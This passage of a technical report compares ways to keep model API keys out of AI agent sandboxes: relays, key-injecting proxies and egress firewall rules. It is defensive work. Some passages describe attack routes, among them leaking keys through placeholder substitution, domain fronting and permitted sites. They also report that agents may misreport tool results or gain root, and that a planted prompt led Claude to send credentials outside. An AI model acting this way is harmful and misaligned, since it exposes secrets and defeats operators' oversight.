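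A limited key is still a bearer credential, so a thief can use it from anywhere. Unit 42 suggests accepting requests only from the company's own network where a provider allows it, which would make the key useless to a reseller. This restriction would not stop hostile code inside the sandbox from using the key. Hostile code can also make requests through a broker, so the broker needs its own budget, but it leaves no provider key in the sandbox to resell.

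A separate key with a tested $50 cap and a low rate limit may well be enough for a small project that uses only public models and stores no files with the provider. The worst likely outcome is a modest bill and an interrupted task, and building a broker could easily cost more. The same limits offer little protection if the key gives access to private documents or a model without safeguards, because a thief can make many requests for $50.

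## How does a relay on the host make model calls for the sandbox?

A relay is a broker that receives the sandbox's model request, sends the provider a new request of its own with the real key, and returns the answer to the sandbox. The agent therefore doesn't need a working key.

Many agents can use a relay after changing only one setting. Their client libraries send requests to a base URL, the first part of the provider's address, which an environment variable can override. For example, setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the relay's address redirects Claude Code's requests without altering the program.

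### One model call through Inspect's bridge

The bridge that Inspect uses to test packaged agents is a relay, which an operator starts with a function called `sandbox_agent_bridge()`. Suppose Claude Code is working on the failing test inside a container, and its harness is about to send the test output to the model. UK AISI describes a route with five steps:

1. Claude Code sends its request to `http://localhost:13131`. The name "localhost" means the machine the program is running on, so the request stays in the container. If Claude Code won't start without a key, the operator can supply a worthless placeholder.
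2. A small server that Inspect started in the container accepts the request. It understands two OpenAI formats, Anthropic's format and Google's.
3. The request crosses to the Inspect process on the host.
4. The host process picks the model and calls the provider with its own credential.
5. The answer returns by the same route, and the small server hands it to Claude Code in Anthropic's format, even if another company's model wrote it.

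The third step uses Inspect's general "sandbox service" feature. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the bridge's model calls run in a "sandbox service task" on the host. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* says this kind of service lets code in the sandbox call functions in the main Inspect process. Each service has a directory inside the sandbox, and the host checks for new requests at intervals. This suggests that a request waits in the directory as a file until the host collects it.

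The host can already run commands inside the container, so the container doesn't have to open a connection to the host. The PyPI page for Inspect's sandbox tools describes Inspect running them with `docker exec`, which starts a program in a running container.

With this bridge, a harness inside the sandbox therefore needs neither a key nor an outbound connection to make model calls. Localhost works even in a container with networking switched off, and UK AISI advises operators testing adversarial models to keep networking off or allow only the hosts a task needs.

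Checking at intervals adds a short delay. The default interval is 0.2 seconds for Docker and two seconds for sandboxes that don't set their own. On average a request waits half the interval, so an agent that makes 200 model calls one after another would lose about 20 seconds in Docker and more than three minutes with the two-second interval. The Docker delay hardly matters when a model takes several seconds to answer.

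Inspect's similarly named `agent_bridge()` function gives no such protection, because it runs a Python agent inside the Inspect process, with access to the host's network and files.

### What changes in the request

The table traces an illustrative request in an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The request is one of the background calls that Claude Code makes to a smaller model.

| Part of the request | Claude Code sends | The host sends | Change |
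|---|---|---|---|
| Address | `localhost:13131` | Anthropic's API | Rewritten |
| Key | A placeholder | The real key | Placeholder dropped, key added |
| `anthropic-beta` header | The name of a beta feature | Nothing, unless the operator has allowed that value | Dropped |
| `model` | `claude-haiku-5-5` | `claude-sonnet-5-5` | Rewritten |
| `max_tokens` | 1,024 | The evaluation's setting or a default | Dropped and replaced |
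| `service_tier` | The agent's choice | The evaluation's setting, if any | Dropped |
| System prompt and conversation | The instructions, the task and the test output | The same | Kept |
| Tools | Shell, file editing and web search | Shell and file editing | Web search dropped |

The bridge drops nearly all of the agent's headers because a header can change the billing, limits or behaviour of the host's requests. An operator can allow particular headers and values, but not credential headers such as `Authorization`. The evaluation's configuration determines the service tier and whether the provider stores the conversation.

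The `max_tokens` setting limits the length of an answer. The bridge drops it because the agent chose it for the model in its own configuration, and a different model may answer the request. If that model spends tokens on reasoning first, a low limit can make the request fail.

The agent must include images and documents in the request as data. If it could supply a web address or a host file path instead, something outside the sandbox would have to fetch the file for it.

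### What the host can do with a request it understands

Inspect's bridge reads the whole request and response, which gives the operator several more controls than a relay that changes only the key before forwarding the request.

The sandboxed agent can reach only models configured for the evaluation. If it requests a model by an unknown name, the bridge uses the evaluation's main model and logs a warning. An operator can map other names to other models, but any program that can call the bridge can then use those names. UK AISI therefore advises against mapping a name to the model that grades or monitors the agent.

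**Counting usage.** Inspect can limit the tokens or dollars that an agent uses. Since the release of 6 October 2026, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*, it has refused to send a model call once the agent has reached a limit. Calls already in progress can still push spending over the limit, but 20 of them at $2 each would add only about $40, less than a thief could spend during the ten-minute delay in Google's caps.

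Inspect logs every model call that goes through the bridge. Its record of what the agent did between calls is less reliable, because the agent runs its own tools and reports the results in its next request. UK AISI warns that the agent can misreport these results, and recommends an agent that runs on the host when the evaluator needs a reliable record of tool calls.

The host can check each tool call in the model's answer before the agent receives it. If a reviewer rejects a call, the host sends the model the reason and requests another answer, and the agent receives only the replacement. The review covers only the command itself, so an approved command that runs tests can still start a malicious package.

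**Guarding tools on the host.** An operator can let the sandboxed agent use a tool that runs on the host, such as a database search. The bridge reads the model's responses, so it can check each tool call against them. It runs the tool only if the model requested it with the same arguments, and only once per request. A script that calls the tool on its own gets an error.

This last check doesn't work for Codex with most current GPT models, because Codex has the model write a short JavaScript program that calls the tools. The bridge can't match the individual tool calls to the request to run that program, so it denies them all. Operators who want to give Codex a host tool have to turn the check off for that tool.

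The bridge withholds tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search and code execution, unless the operator grants them. Otherwise, an agent in a container with no network could reach the web by naming one of these tools in its request. However, most of the ready-made agents in UK AISI's Inspect SWE package grant web search by default.

The bridge also rejects requests that refer to an earlier answer stored at OpenAI instead of including the conversation, because it doesn't store answers. This doesn't affect ordinary Codex requests, which include the whole conversation.

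### What translation costs

Someone has to keep a relay like this compatible with every agent, client library and provider it connects. UK AISI published 24 releases of Inspect between 16 September and 31 October 2026, and at least 14 of them changed the bridges.

Several of the changes fixed translation errors. For example, until the release of 16 September, sandboxed agents using OpenAI's Responses format stalled after one turn if the model called a tool, because the bridge left out an identifier that the agent's software required.

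Streaming caused a different fault. A provider can send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it, so the success status code goes out before the answer is complete. If something then fails, the error has to arrive inside the stream. Until 9 October, the bridge turned such errors into malformed success responses.

New versions of client libraries also broke the bridge. Requests in Anthropic's format failed with version 1.8.0 of Anthropic's library until a fix on 22 September, and streaming in the Responses format failed with version 3.31 of OpenAI's Python library until 28 October. Support for new provider features can lag too, and the option to let approved Anthropic beta features through was added only on 15 October.

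Some of the 14 releases added features rather than fixing failures, and others concerned host tools, which a simpler relay wouldn't offer. UK AISI also fixes problems quickly. But a small team that writes its own translating relay takes on similar work, and it would be sensible to pin the versions of the agent and its libraries and test each upgrade.

Translation can also affect what a benchmark measures. By default, the bridge discards some of Claude Code's settings and sends its small background calls to the main model, so the benchmark tests a slightly different product from the one customers use. Operators can reduce the difference by forwarding the settings and mapping the smaller model's name to the smaller model.

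A relay also depends on the agent using the base URL it is given. Coder, which sells development environments that companies host themselves, has a relay called AI Bridge. Coder's *AI Bridge Proxy* says that many popular coding tools don't support a custom base URL. Coder therefore offers a second component that intercepts traffic to AI providers, decrypts it and passes it to the relay. This component works with more tools because most of them respect a general proxy setting, but it needs its own certificate to decrypt the traffic. In a container with no network, an agent that ignores the base URL can't reach a model.

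### Middleman, a relay shared by many evaluations

Inspect's bridge serves one sandboxed agent from the evaluation process. METR runs many evaluations at once on a platform called Hawk, and these evaluations share a separate relay that holds METR's provider keys. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes this relay, which runs as a service on Amazon's cloud and receives requests over the network.

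The runner, the process that runs Inspect for an evaluation, calls Middleman with a scoped credential. Middleman checks which models the runner may use, then calls the provider with the real key. If the evaluation also uses Inspect's bridge, a model call passes through two relays. The bridge carries the call from the agent to the runner, which sends it to Middleman, and Middleman sends it to the provider.

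The second relay protects the provider keys if an attacker compromises the first relay's host. An attacker who escapes from the sandbox into the evaluation process would find the runner's credential instead of a provider key. That credential does not work at the provider and gives access only to the models that Middleman permits. Hawk also allows users to bypass Middleman and give the runner a provider key, which removes this protection.

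METR puts each model in a group and gives each user permission for particular groups. A request for a forbidden model gets the same error as a request for one that doesn't exist, so nobody can discover a secret model by guessing names. A UK AISI test of what an agent could learn about its sandbox shows why hiding names matters. A single API call returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, and the agent used them to reconstruct the institute's research history.

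METR explains that Middleman verifies access tokens itself, so a person whose access has been withdrawn can keep using an existing token until it expires. With Amazon's login service, access tokens last an hour by default.

Middleman does much less translation than Inspect's bridge. It once offered a single format for all providers, but METR has removed that interface, and callers now use each provider's own format. Some models that only the old interface served still appear in Middleman's lists, though no caller can reach them. Keeping the provider's format leaves fewer places for a translation error, but it doesn't end the upkeep:

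- Codex asks its provider for a catalogue of models. Middleman fetches the right catalogue from Codex's public repository and removes the models that the caller can't use. If the catalogue doesn't list the "Ultrafast" service tier, Codex ignores a user's request for it without any message.
- Middleman needs time limits for streamed answers. By default it allows 30 minutes between pieces and two hours in total. METR notes that an answer of 64,000 tokens at 20 tokens a second takes about an hour. When Middleman does cut off a standard stream, it sends an error in the provider's own format so that the client can retry normally.
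- Amazon's Bedrock service can store answers for later use, but all of Middleman's callers share one Bedrock account and one store. Middleman turns storage off and refuses requests that refer to a stored answer, because otherwise one caller might be able to retrieve another's.

A shared relay also makes spending easier to trace. Middleman can attribute usage to a person, team, job or task, though its per-job and per-task token counts go back only to 18 September 2026, months after the theft of METR's key. Staff could compare these counts with the provider's usage records and look for calls that bypassed the relay, such as those a thief makes with a copied key.

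The drawback of Middleman is that many evaluations depend on one service, which has access to the keys for more than a dozen providers. It runs as a single copy by default, so a fault can stop every evaluation that uses it. METR offers a mode that runs several copies, which need a shared cache to stay consistent.

### Which channel carries the request out?

Agents are built to send requests to a web address, so a relay setup often starts with a local port (a numbered connection point on localhost), such as Inspect's port 13131. A local port inside the container can't reach the host by itself, so the program listening there must pass the request on through another channel.

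| Channel | How the request reaches the relay | Network access needed | What else in the sandbox can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local port | A program in the sandbox accepts it and passes it on through another channel | None | Normally any process |
| Unix socket | A program on the host listens at a special file that the operator has mounted in the container | None | Any process with permission to open the file |
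| File or command channel | The host reaches into the sandbox and collects it | None | Processes running as the permitted user, and root |
| Private network address | It travels over a network connection | Only to the relay | Any process that can open the connection and supply any token the relay requires |

In the Unix socket arrangement Anthropic describes for Claude Code, the operator starts the container with `--network none`, so direct connections to other hosts fail, and mounts the socket of a proxy running on the host. Claude Code still needs a web address, so a small program in the container listens on a local port and passes everything to the socket. Using a socket avoids Inspect's checking delay, but the sandbox must be able to share one with the host. Inspect's method needs only a way to run commands and move files, so it may suit a sandbox on a remote machine better.

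A relay reached at a network address can serve a sandbox in another company's data centre. Listen Labs' *We Lied to Our Claude Code Agent* describes an agent in a cloud sandbox whose base URL points to Listen Labs' own proxy. The sandbox holds a dummy key, and its network rules block all outbound traffic except to that proxy. The proxy replaces the dummy key with the real one and forwards the request, so there is very little translation to maintain.

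The proxy in that setup has a public web address, so it has to recognize requests from its own sandboxes. Listen Labs puts a token in the base URL for this. Such a token should ideally be a run token, which is valid only at the broker and for one task or session. Untrusted code can read it as easily as a forwarded key, but a thief can't use it at the provider, and it stops working when the run ends.

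Some frameworks hide the choice of address from the agent. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_evaluator.sandbox.base* contains a function that takes the address of an outside service and returns the one to use inside the sandbox. For an isolated sandbox on Amazon's cloud, it returns the address of a tunnel endpoint. For a sandbox that shares its host's network, it returns the original address and so provides no isolation.

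UK AISI warns, in connection with another Inspect service, that some setups let a container connect to the host's local ports. Docker Desktop does this when its sandbox networking is on. In such setups, a relay on a local port needs its own check on callers.

None of these channels can verify that a request comes from the agent itself. Inspect makes its service directory private to one user, but by default the local port in front of it accepts requests from any process in the sandbox. So the package that runs during the failing test can also request model calls, although it can't read the key. Web pages open in a browser inside the sandbox can't make these requests, because the port accepts only JSON and doesn't answer the permission checks that browsers make before sending it.

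Running the agent under its own user account can narrow this access. Inspect Swarm, a framework that gives each agent a separate account, can restrict the bridge to that account. The bridge still can't distinguish the harness from a test suite that the harness starts under the same account, and a process with root access can act as any user. UK AISI warns that a capable model may gain root access in its container, which would also let it alter the answers the agent receives from the bridge.

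## How does a proxy add the key to requests leaving the sandbox?

An injecting proxy is a broker on the host's outbound network path that adds the real key to requests the sandbox has addressed to the provider. The agent doesn't need a new base URL, as it would with a relay, so Claude Code still calls `api.anthropic.com`.

Docker Sandboxes works this way. It runs each agent on the developer's computer in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent holds only a placeholder where its software expects a key.

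### One request through Docker Sandboxes

Before starting the agent, the developer runs `sbx secret set anthropic` on the host and enters the key at a prompt. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the command saves the key in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without a keychain, it saves the key in a file protected only by file permissions.

The developer can also store a reference to an entry in a password manager, or a command that prints the key. The proxy then fetches the key when needed and caches it for 55 minutes by default. Docker advises keeping any helper program that retrieves the key outside folders the sandbox can write to. The host runs the helper, so untrusted code with write access could edit it to run commands on the host.

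Inside the microVM, the agent finds a string such as `proxy-managed` in place of the key. Suppose Claude Code is about to send the output of the failing test to the model. Docker's *Architecture* divides the request's journey into six steps:

1. Claude Code prepares an ordinary request to `api.anthropic.com`, with the placeholder where the key would go.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches a proxy on the host.
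3. The proxy checks whether the network policy permits the destination.
4. The proxy finds the credential that matches the destination. Here it's the `anthropic` key.
5. The proxy overwrites the authentication header with the real key and forwards the request.
6. Anthropic's answer returns through the proxy to Claude Code.

A package that searches the environment while the tests run finds only `proxy-managed`. The design never puts the real key in the microVM, although a flaw in November 2026 showed that an implementation can fail to match the design.

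Docker decides in advance which domains may receive each key. Its built-in `anthropic` service covers four domains, including `claude.ai`, `console.anthropic.com` and the API's domain. The developer can also install kits, which are packages that set up an agent and declare the services it uses. If a kit didn't ship with Docker Sandboxes, a prompt appears and the developer must approve each credential the kit requests and the domains that may receive it. Nobody can answer the prompt in an unattended run, so the sandbox starts without the credential.

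### Why the proxy has to decrypt the request

HTTPS encrypts requests with TLS (Transport Layer Security). A proxy that only forwards encrypted traffic can usually see which host it is for, but can't read or change the headers. To add the key to a header, the proxy has to be the endpoint of the sandbox's TLS connection so that it can decrypt the request. This is called TLS interception. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) calls it "man-in-the-middle by design", after the attack that uses the same technique.

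TLS normally prevents interception. A server proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, and the client checks that it trusts that authority. The proxy has no genuine certificate for `api.anthropic.com`, so the sandbox software creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities.

microsandbox, another sandbox tool, documents the rest of the process. When a program in the sandbox opens an HTTPS connection, the host's proxy intercepts the opening exchange, generates a certificate for the requested domain and signs it with the private authority. The proxy then opens its own TLS connection to the real server and joins the two connections. Between them, the request exists in plain text on the host, and the proxy can add the key there.

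This also leaves the proxy to check Anthropic's identity, because only the proxy receives Anthropic's certificate. Claude Code checks the one that the proxy made. If the proxy skipped its own check, it could send the key to an impostor.

Anyone who obtains the private authority's signing key can impersonate any website to a sandbox that trusts that authority. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps the signing key only in a process outside the sandbox. By default, microsandbox uses one authority for all sandboxes on a machine, though operators can supply their own. A separate authority for each sandbox is safer because a leaked key then affects only one sandbox.

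### What interception breaks

Some programs accept only a particular certificate or certificate authority for a given host, a precaution called certificate pinning. They reject the proxy's certificate even though the rest of the sandbox trusts it. Operators can exempt such hosts from interception in microsandbox, but the proxy then can't add a key to requests to those hosts.

Other programs ignore the system's list of trusted authorities and use their own. LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building and running agents, sets the common environment variables that point these programs to the system list. Docker's *Troubleshooting* warns against pointing a variable such as `SSL_CERT_FILE` at only a company's internal certificate, because that replaces the system list and makes requests through the credential proxy fail.

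Containers inside the sandbox cause a similar problem. Coding agents often build and run containers, and each container has its own list of trusted certificate authorities. A build that downloads a package over HTTPS can fail until someone copies the proxy's certificate into the image.

A request can also reach the network without passing through the part of the proxy that adds keys. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a forward proxy, which programs use because their settings name it, and a transparent proxy, which catches the remaining traffic. Both enforce the network policy, but only the forward proxy adds credentials. If a program in a nested container lacks the proxy settings, it will send its placeholder to the provider and get an authentication error. Docker's policy log records which path each request took.

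In all these cases, the request fails and the key stays on the host. The main danger is that a developer will paste the real key into the sandbox to get rid of the error.

### Should the proxy overwrite a header or replace a placeholder?

An injecting proxy can add the key in two ways. It can set a fixed header on every request to a known host, overwriting any value the sandbox sent in that header, or it can search the request for a placeholder and replace it with the real key. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* documents a product that offers both. Docker overwrites a header for its built-in services and replaces placeholders for "custom secrets". This experimental feature is for cases such as an agent that checks the format of its key at start-up and would reject `proxy-managed`.

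Overwriting the header prevents untrusted code from choosing where the key appears. It also replaces any key that a hostile program puts in that header to reach the attacker's own account at the same provider. But the operator has to know which header the provider reads, and needs a more specific rule when one host takes several keys. LangSmith's rules can match the request's path or another header.

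Replacing a placeholder is useful when a service expects the key somewhere unusual. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, can replace placeholders in headers, URL paths and query parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, operators can also allow replacement in supported request bodies and in text messages on WebSocket connections, which stay open for traffic in both directions.

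This flexibility lets code in the sandbox choose where the real key goes. Varlock, which makes another such proxy, gives an example in *Proxy routing rules*, where an agent asks a permitted mail service to send an email with the placeholder in its body. If the proxy replaces the placeholder there, the mail service sends the real key to the email's recipient.

A model provider can return a key in much the same way. Suppose a malicious package sends the model the prompt "repeat this string", followed by the placeholder. If the proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies, the provider receives the real key in the prompt. The model may well repeat the key in its answer, which is sent back to the sandbox. A check on the destination would not prevent this leak, because the request went to the correct host.

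Limiting where the proxy replaces placeholders prevents this. Varlock replaces them only in headers by default, as does Gondolin, a sandbox tool from Earendil Works. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said the proxy would replace a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in the request. Docker's current rule allows replacement only in the headers configured for that secret, not in request bodies.

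A destination can still return a key it received in a header, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Overwriting has the same weakness. Docker's proxy therefore searches responses for any custom secret it has just inserted and masks it. It recognises the original value and three common encodings, but it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages and can miss a secret that the service has split across several fields. Docker documents this masking only for custom secrets, so with a built-in service the operator relies on the provider not to send the key back.

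Varlock also masks responses, but only small, uncompressed text ones, and the masking isn't meant to be a security boundary. The program in the sandbox can request a compressed response, which passes through unchecked. Docker's proxy closes this gap by returning an error when it can't read a response's encoding, but this makes some legitimate requests fail.

Neither rule is enough for services that expect a signature instead of a fixed key. Requests to Amazon's cloud, including its Bedrock model service, usually carry a signature computed from a secret and the request. LangSmith gives the sandbox placeholder Amazon credentials so that Amazon's client software will start. It then replaces the resulting signature with a real one outside the sandbox. OpenShell can also re-sign requests to Amazon.

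### Which requests should receive the key?

Origin binding means attaching a key only to requests for the provider it belongs to. A relay follows this rule almost automatically because its operator configures where it sends each request. An injecting proxy has to apply the rule to every request because untrusted code chooses the destination. The table shows what a correct proxy should do with an Anthropic key.

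| Request from the sandbox | What the proxy should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right host: `https://api.anthropic.com/v1/messages` | Add the key and forward the request | The key belongs to this provider |
| Wrong host: `https://collector.example/upload`, with the placeholder in a header | Withhold the key, then reject the request or forward the placeholder unchanged | The placeholder is worthless to the recipient |
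| Plain HTTP: `http://api.anthropic.com/v1/messages` | Withhold the key, and preferably reject the request | Anyone on the route could read the key, and no certificate proves who is receiving it |
| Redirect: the right host replies that the client should go to `https://collector.example` | Return the redirect to the sandbox and treat the next request as a new one to the wrong host | Permission to send the key to one host doesn't extend to another |

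Products differ in how they handle a request that would send the key to the wrong host. OpenShell rejects the request with a 403 error and records a security finding, and Gondolin also blocks it. Novita, which sells hosted sandboxes, substitutes the real value only when the host is on the secret's allowed list, so any other host gets at most the placeholder. Both approaches protect the key, but rejecting the request also lets the operator know that something tried to send the credential to the wrong host.

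They also differ on plain HTTP. Docker forwards the request without adding the key if the network policy allows the destination. It doesn't remove a credential that the program supplied, so a real key sent this way would cross the network unencrypted. LangChain documents a 403 error for plain HTTP requests that match LangSmith's Amazon or Google credentials. For ordinary header rules, it says both HTTP and HTTPS pass through the proxy that injects credentials. An operator should test such a rule over plain HTTP with a dummy secret before using it with a model key.

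Redirects are less dangerous with an injecting proxy than with a forwarded key, provided the proxy lets the client follow them. Many web libraries follow redirects automatically, and a badly written one might send the authentication header to the new host. Inside the sandbox, that header contains only a placeholder. The main danger is a proxy that follows the redirect itself and sends the real key to the new host.

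The proxy also needs a reliable way to identify the host. A program names its destination in the address lookup, in the TLS connection and in the encrypted request, and a hostile program can make these names differ. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* acknowledges one form of this, called domain fronting, in which a request for a permitted domain reaches a different site on the same shared network. According to microsandbox's *Secrets*, the tool checks permitted hosts against both the address lookup and the TLS connection.

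A correct binding can still be too broad. Docker lets a custom secret cover every subdomain of a domain, which is risky if strangers can host pages on some of them. OpenShell allows narrower bindings, which can specify the port and path as well as the host. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a successful GitHub request from a program that held no credential, which is some direct evidence that a binding can work without exposing the key.

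### How LangSmith and OpenShell differ

LangSmith's auth proxy works much like Docker's, but it runs on the machines that host LangSmith's sandboxes. Each rule names one or more hosts and the headers to write, whose values can come from secrets in the customer's LangSmith workspace. The proxy applies the first rule that matches, so a specific rule has to come before a general one. A rule can also set a placeholder variable for programs that can't start without a key.

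LangSmith's proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic only when a rule or callback covers the destination host. Other HTTPS traffic normally passes through unchanged, which limits what the proxy can read and what interception can break. If the customer asks LangSmith to label every outgoing request with public information, such as an agent's name, the proxy has to decrypt all the HTTPS traffic it handles.

The callback is useful when each user or sandbox needs a different credential. The proxy gets the headers to add from the customer's own server instead of storing a fixed value. Its call to that server includes a signed statement of which sandbox sent the request, and the proxy reuses the returned headers for a set time before calling again. If the server doesn't return a valid response, LangSmith rejects the sandbox's request instead of sending it without a credential.

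OpenShell lets a sandbox reach a model either at the provider's own address, using the placeholders described above, or at `https://inference.local`, an address that exists only for sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, when a request goes to `inference.local`, OpenShell removes the caller's credentials, discards all but a short list of headers, sets the model, adds the real key and forwards the request to the configured provider.

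| | LangSmith's auth proxy | OpenShell's `inference.local` |
|---|---|---|
| Address the agent calls | The provider's own | `https://inference.local` |
| Model | The one the agent requests | The one the operator has configured |
| Headers | Adds or replaces those named in the rule | Keeps only an approved list and adds the key |
| Type of request | Any request that matches the rule | Only listed model API requests |
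| Credential | Can vary by host, path, header or sandbox | The same for every sandbox on the gateway |

By this report's definitions, this route is a relay, because the agent has to call a new address and OpenShell chooses the destination and the model, although NVIDIA says that OpenShell "injects" the key. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product, uses this route to keep the choice of provider and the credentials outside the sandbox.

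The OpenShell route prevents untrusted code from requesting a more expensive model or calling an unrelated part of the provider's API. It is also less flexible, because all sandboxes on a gateway share one model. Claude Code's small background calls therefore go to the same model as its main work. Requests time out after 60 seconds by default, and NVIDIA advises raising this limit for models that reason at length before answering.

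LangSmith's proxy is better for an agent that uses several providers or needs a new provider feature right away. The operator then depends on the provider account's limits to control which models the agent can use and how much it can spend.

### When a real secret still enters the sandbox

Docker's credential proxy protects only the credentials it manages. According to Docker's FAQ, a developer can put any value into a sandbox with the `--env` option or by adding it to the start-up file `/etc/sandbox-persistent.sh`. A real model key added either way is forwarded into the sandbox itself.

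A real key left in the variable is easy to miss because Docker's proxy adds the stored key whatever value the variable holds, so the agent works normally either way. Developers can check by printing the variable inside the sandbox. If the real key appears, they should delete it and also replace it at the provider.

Project files can also bring secrets into the sandbox. By default, `sbx run` shares the current directory, including any `.env` file. Docker's clone mode gives the agent a private copy of the repository to edit, but it also mounts the original repository, including files Git ignores, so that programs can read it.

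OAuth login tokens need separate handling because they first arrive in a response. When someone signs in to an agent, the login service sends back a token, which the agent would normally save. Docker's proxy usually keeps the token on the host and gives the sandbox a placeholder. If a kit sets `passthrough: true`, the real token enters the sandbox instead. According to Docker's earlier documentation, the proxy didn't manage OAuth logins for third-party agents, so a login inside one of those sandboxes saved the real token there.

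Users can make a similar mistake in LangSmith by putting a real key in a rule's environment variables. These variables are plain text, readable in the sandbox and through LangSmith's API, so they should hold only placeholders. LangSmith rejects some real credentials that users put in the wrong place, such as plain-text Amazon keys in an authentication rule. Catching every model key this way would be harder, since each provider uses its own format and a customer can give a variable any name.

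### When is a relay the better choice?

A relay is usually the better choice when the model key is the only secret an agent needs and the agent accepts a custom base URL. The relay's operator fixes the destination, so untrusted code can't choose where the relay sends the key. The sandbox may not need network access. A relay on a local port or socket also avoids TLS interception, because the agent can call it over plain HTTP without the request crossing a network.

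A relay is also well suited to enforcing limits that depend on a request's content, such as which models the agent may use. An injecting proxy could do the same, since it has the decrypted request, but its developers would have to add code to interpret each provider's format. The proxy would then need much of the same maintenance as a relay.

An injecting proxy makes more sense when the agent ignores the base URL, or when it also needs credentials for services such as GitHub and a private package registry. One proxy can handle all of these, and the agent's tools can keep using each service's normal address. It also suits benchmarks meant to measure a packaged agent as customers use it, because the request reaches the provider with little changed except the key. The operator has to maintain the certificates, route all relevant traffic through the proxy and make sure each key goes only to its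 own provider.

You can't always tell from a product's name which design it uses. Maiti's "credential proxy" for the hospital software company is a relay, because each agent calls it at a local address, `localhost:8443`. The same proxy handles GitHub and Google credentials, so a relay can handle several services if the operator gives the agent's tools a local address for each one. Setting up those addresses is manageable for three or four services, but an agent that calls dozens of APIs is easier to run behind an injecting proxy.

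An operator can also use both, sending the agent's model calls to a relay that controls which models it uses and how much it spends, while an injecting proxy adds credentials to all other requests. This costs more to run, but the model key never depends on the proxy's host matching, and the agent's other tools don't need to be configured with new addresses.

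## Which network rules must surround the broker?

The network rules should block every outbound connection from the sandbox except those to the broker and to any named sites the task needs. This is called an egress allowlist. If the broker collects requests through a file or a socket, as Inspect's bridge can, the operator can switch off the sandbox's network without needing an allowlist. But many tasks involve installing packages or reading documentation online, so the operator has to decide which sites to allow.

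A broker without network rules protects only the keys it holds. The package that runs during the failing test can't read the model key, but it can read the source code and any other secrets in the sandbox and send them to any server. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. One of the prompt's setup steps told Claude to read the employee's Amazon credentials file and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. A broker for the model key would not have prevented this, because the stolen credentials were for a different service. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work against such a prompt, especially egress controls and keeping the file out of reach.

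An allowlist without a broker leaves a readable key in the sandbox, and code there may be able to send it out through any permitted site. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* examines the firewall in Anthropic's template for running Claude Code in a development container. The firewall permitted npm's package registry and GitHub, among other sites. Formal, which sells access-control software, points out that code in the container could hide a secret in a new npm package or post it on GitHub as a gist, a short shared note. The firewall also allowed connections to any address on port 22, the usual port for remote logins, so code could send the secret to a server that wasn't on the allowlist.

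### Why proxy settings are not enough

Operators often direct a program's traffic to a proxy by setting environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Most web libraries respect these variables, but a program can ignore them. Simon Edwardsson's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* shows that a few lines of Python can open a connection directly to another server.

Docker offers a stronger control called an internal network, which has no route to the outside world. The operator connects the agent's container only to this network and connects the proxy's container to both this network and the internet. This blocks the direct connection, but simedw lists several remaining gaps:

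- Docker still provides a service for looking up domain names, and lookups can carry data out.
- The agent can reach every open port on the proxy's container, and any other container on the same network.
- It may be able to reach services on the host.
- IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, may provide another route.

V7 therefore adds firewall rules on the host. CNCF's *Network boundary for AI agents using NGINX and OpenTelemetry* (2026) takes the same approach with a different proxy and drops all other outbound traffic "so there is no second path".

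### A default-deny rule set, in order

V7 gives each agent run its own bridge, a virtual network switch on the host, with its own firewall rules. Linux checks each packet against the rules in order until one accepts or drops it. The table lists the rules in the order V7 uses in production.

| Rule | Traffic | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Packets that belong or relate to an open connection | Accept | Avoids rechecking every packet |
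| 2 | Loopback, which is traffic from a machine to itself | Accept | Local programs need it |
| 3 | ICMP, the protocol `ping` uses | Drop | The agent doesn't need it, and it can carry hidden data |
| 4 | UDP, which most name lookups use | Drop | Stops name lookups |
| 5 | New TCP connections above a set rate | Drop | Limits bursts |
| 6 | New TCP connections when too many are open | Drop | Limits the total |
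| 7 | New TCP connections to the proxy's address and port | Accept | The one permitted way out |
| 8 | Everything else | Log and drop | Denies by default |

A TCP connection can open only if a later rule has accepted its first packet, so Rule 1 is less permissive than it looks. Rule 1 also lets open connections continue if the operator tightens the list during a run. Rule 2 probably matches very little, because a container's loopback traffic normally stays inside the container.

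The two limits come before rule 7, so they also apply to connections to the proxy. If they came after it, a faulty script could open thousands of connections to the proxy, which other runs share. V7 also caps each bridge's bandwidth.

These eight rules cover only packets that the host forwards elsewhere. Linux applies a separate set of rules to packets addressed to the host itself. Without a rule in that set, untrusted code could connect to the host's address on the bridge and reach, for example, a database the operator did not mean to expose. V7's extra rule drops all traffic from the bridge to the host except traffic to the proxy's port.

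IPv6 also needs separate treatment because IPv4 rules don't apply to it. V7 disables IPv6 on the bridge. An operator who needs it has to write matching IPv6 rules.

These rules work only if code in the sandbox can't change or bypass them. So the container must not run in Docker's privileged mode, have permission to administer the network, or share the host's network.

### Three packets through the rules

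Suppose Claude Code is about to send the output of the failing test to the model. It reads the proxy's name from its settings and finds the matching address in a local file, so it doesn't need a name lookup. Its first packet is a request to open a TCP connection to the proxy. The packet doesn't match rules 1 to 4 and is within the limits in rules 5 and 6, so it reaches rule 7, which accepts it. If the proxy listens on the host's address on the bridge, as V7's can, the packet instead goes through the host's separate rules, which accept it because it is for the proxy's port.

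Claude Code then sends the proxy a run token and requests a connection to `api.anthropic.com`. The proxy checks the token and the domain, looks up Anthropic's address and adds the real key to the request. The remaining packets on Claude Code's connection to the proxy match rule 1.

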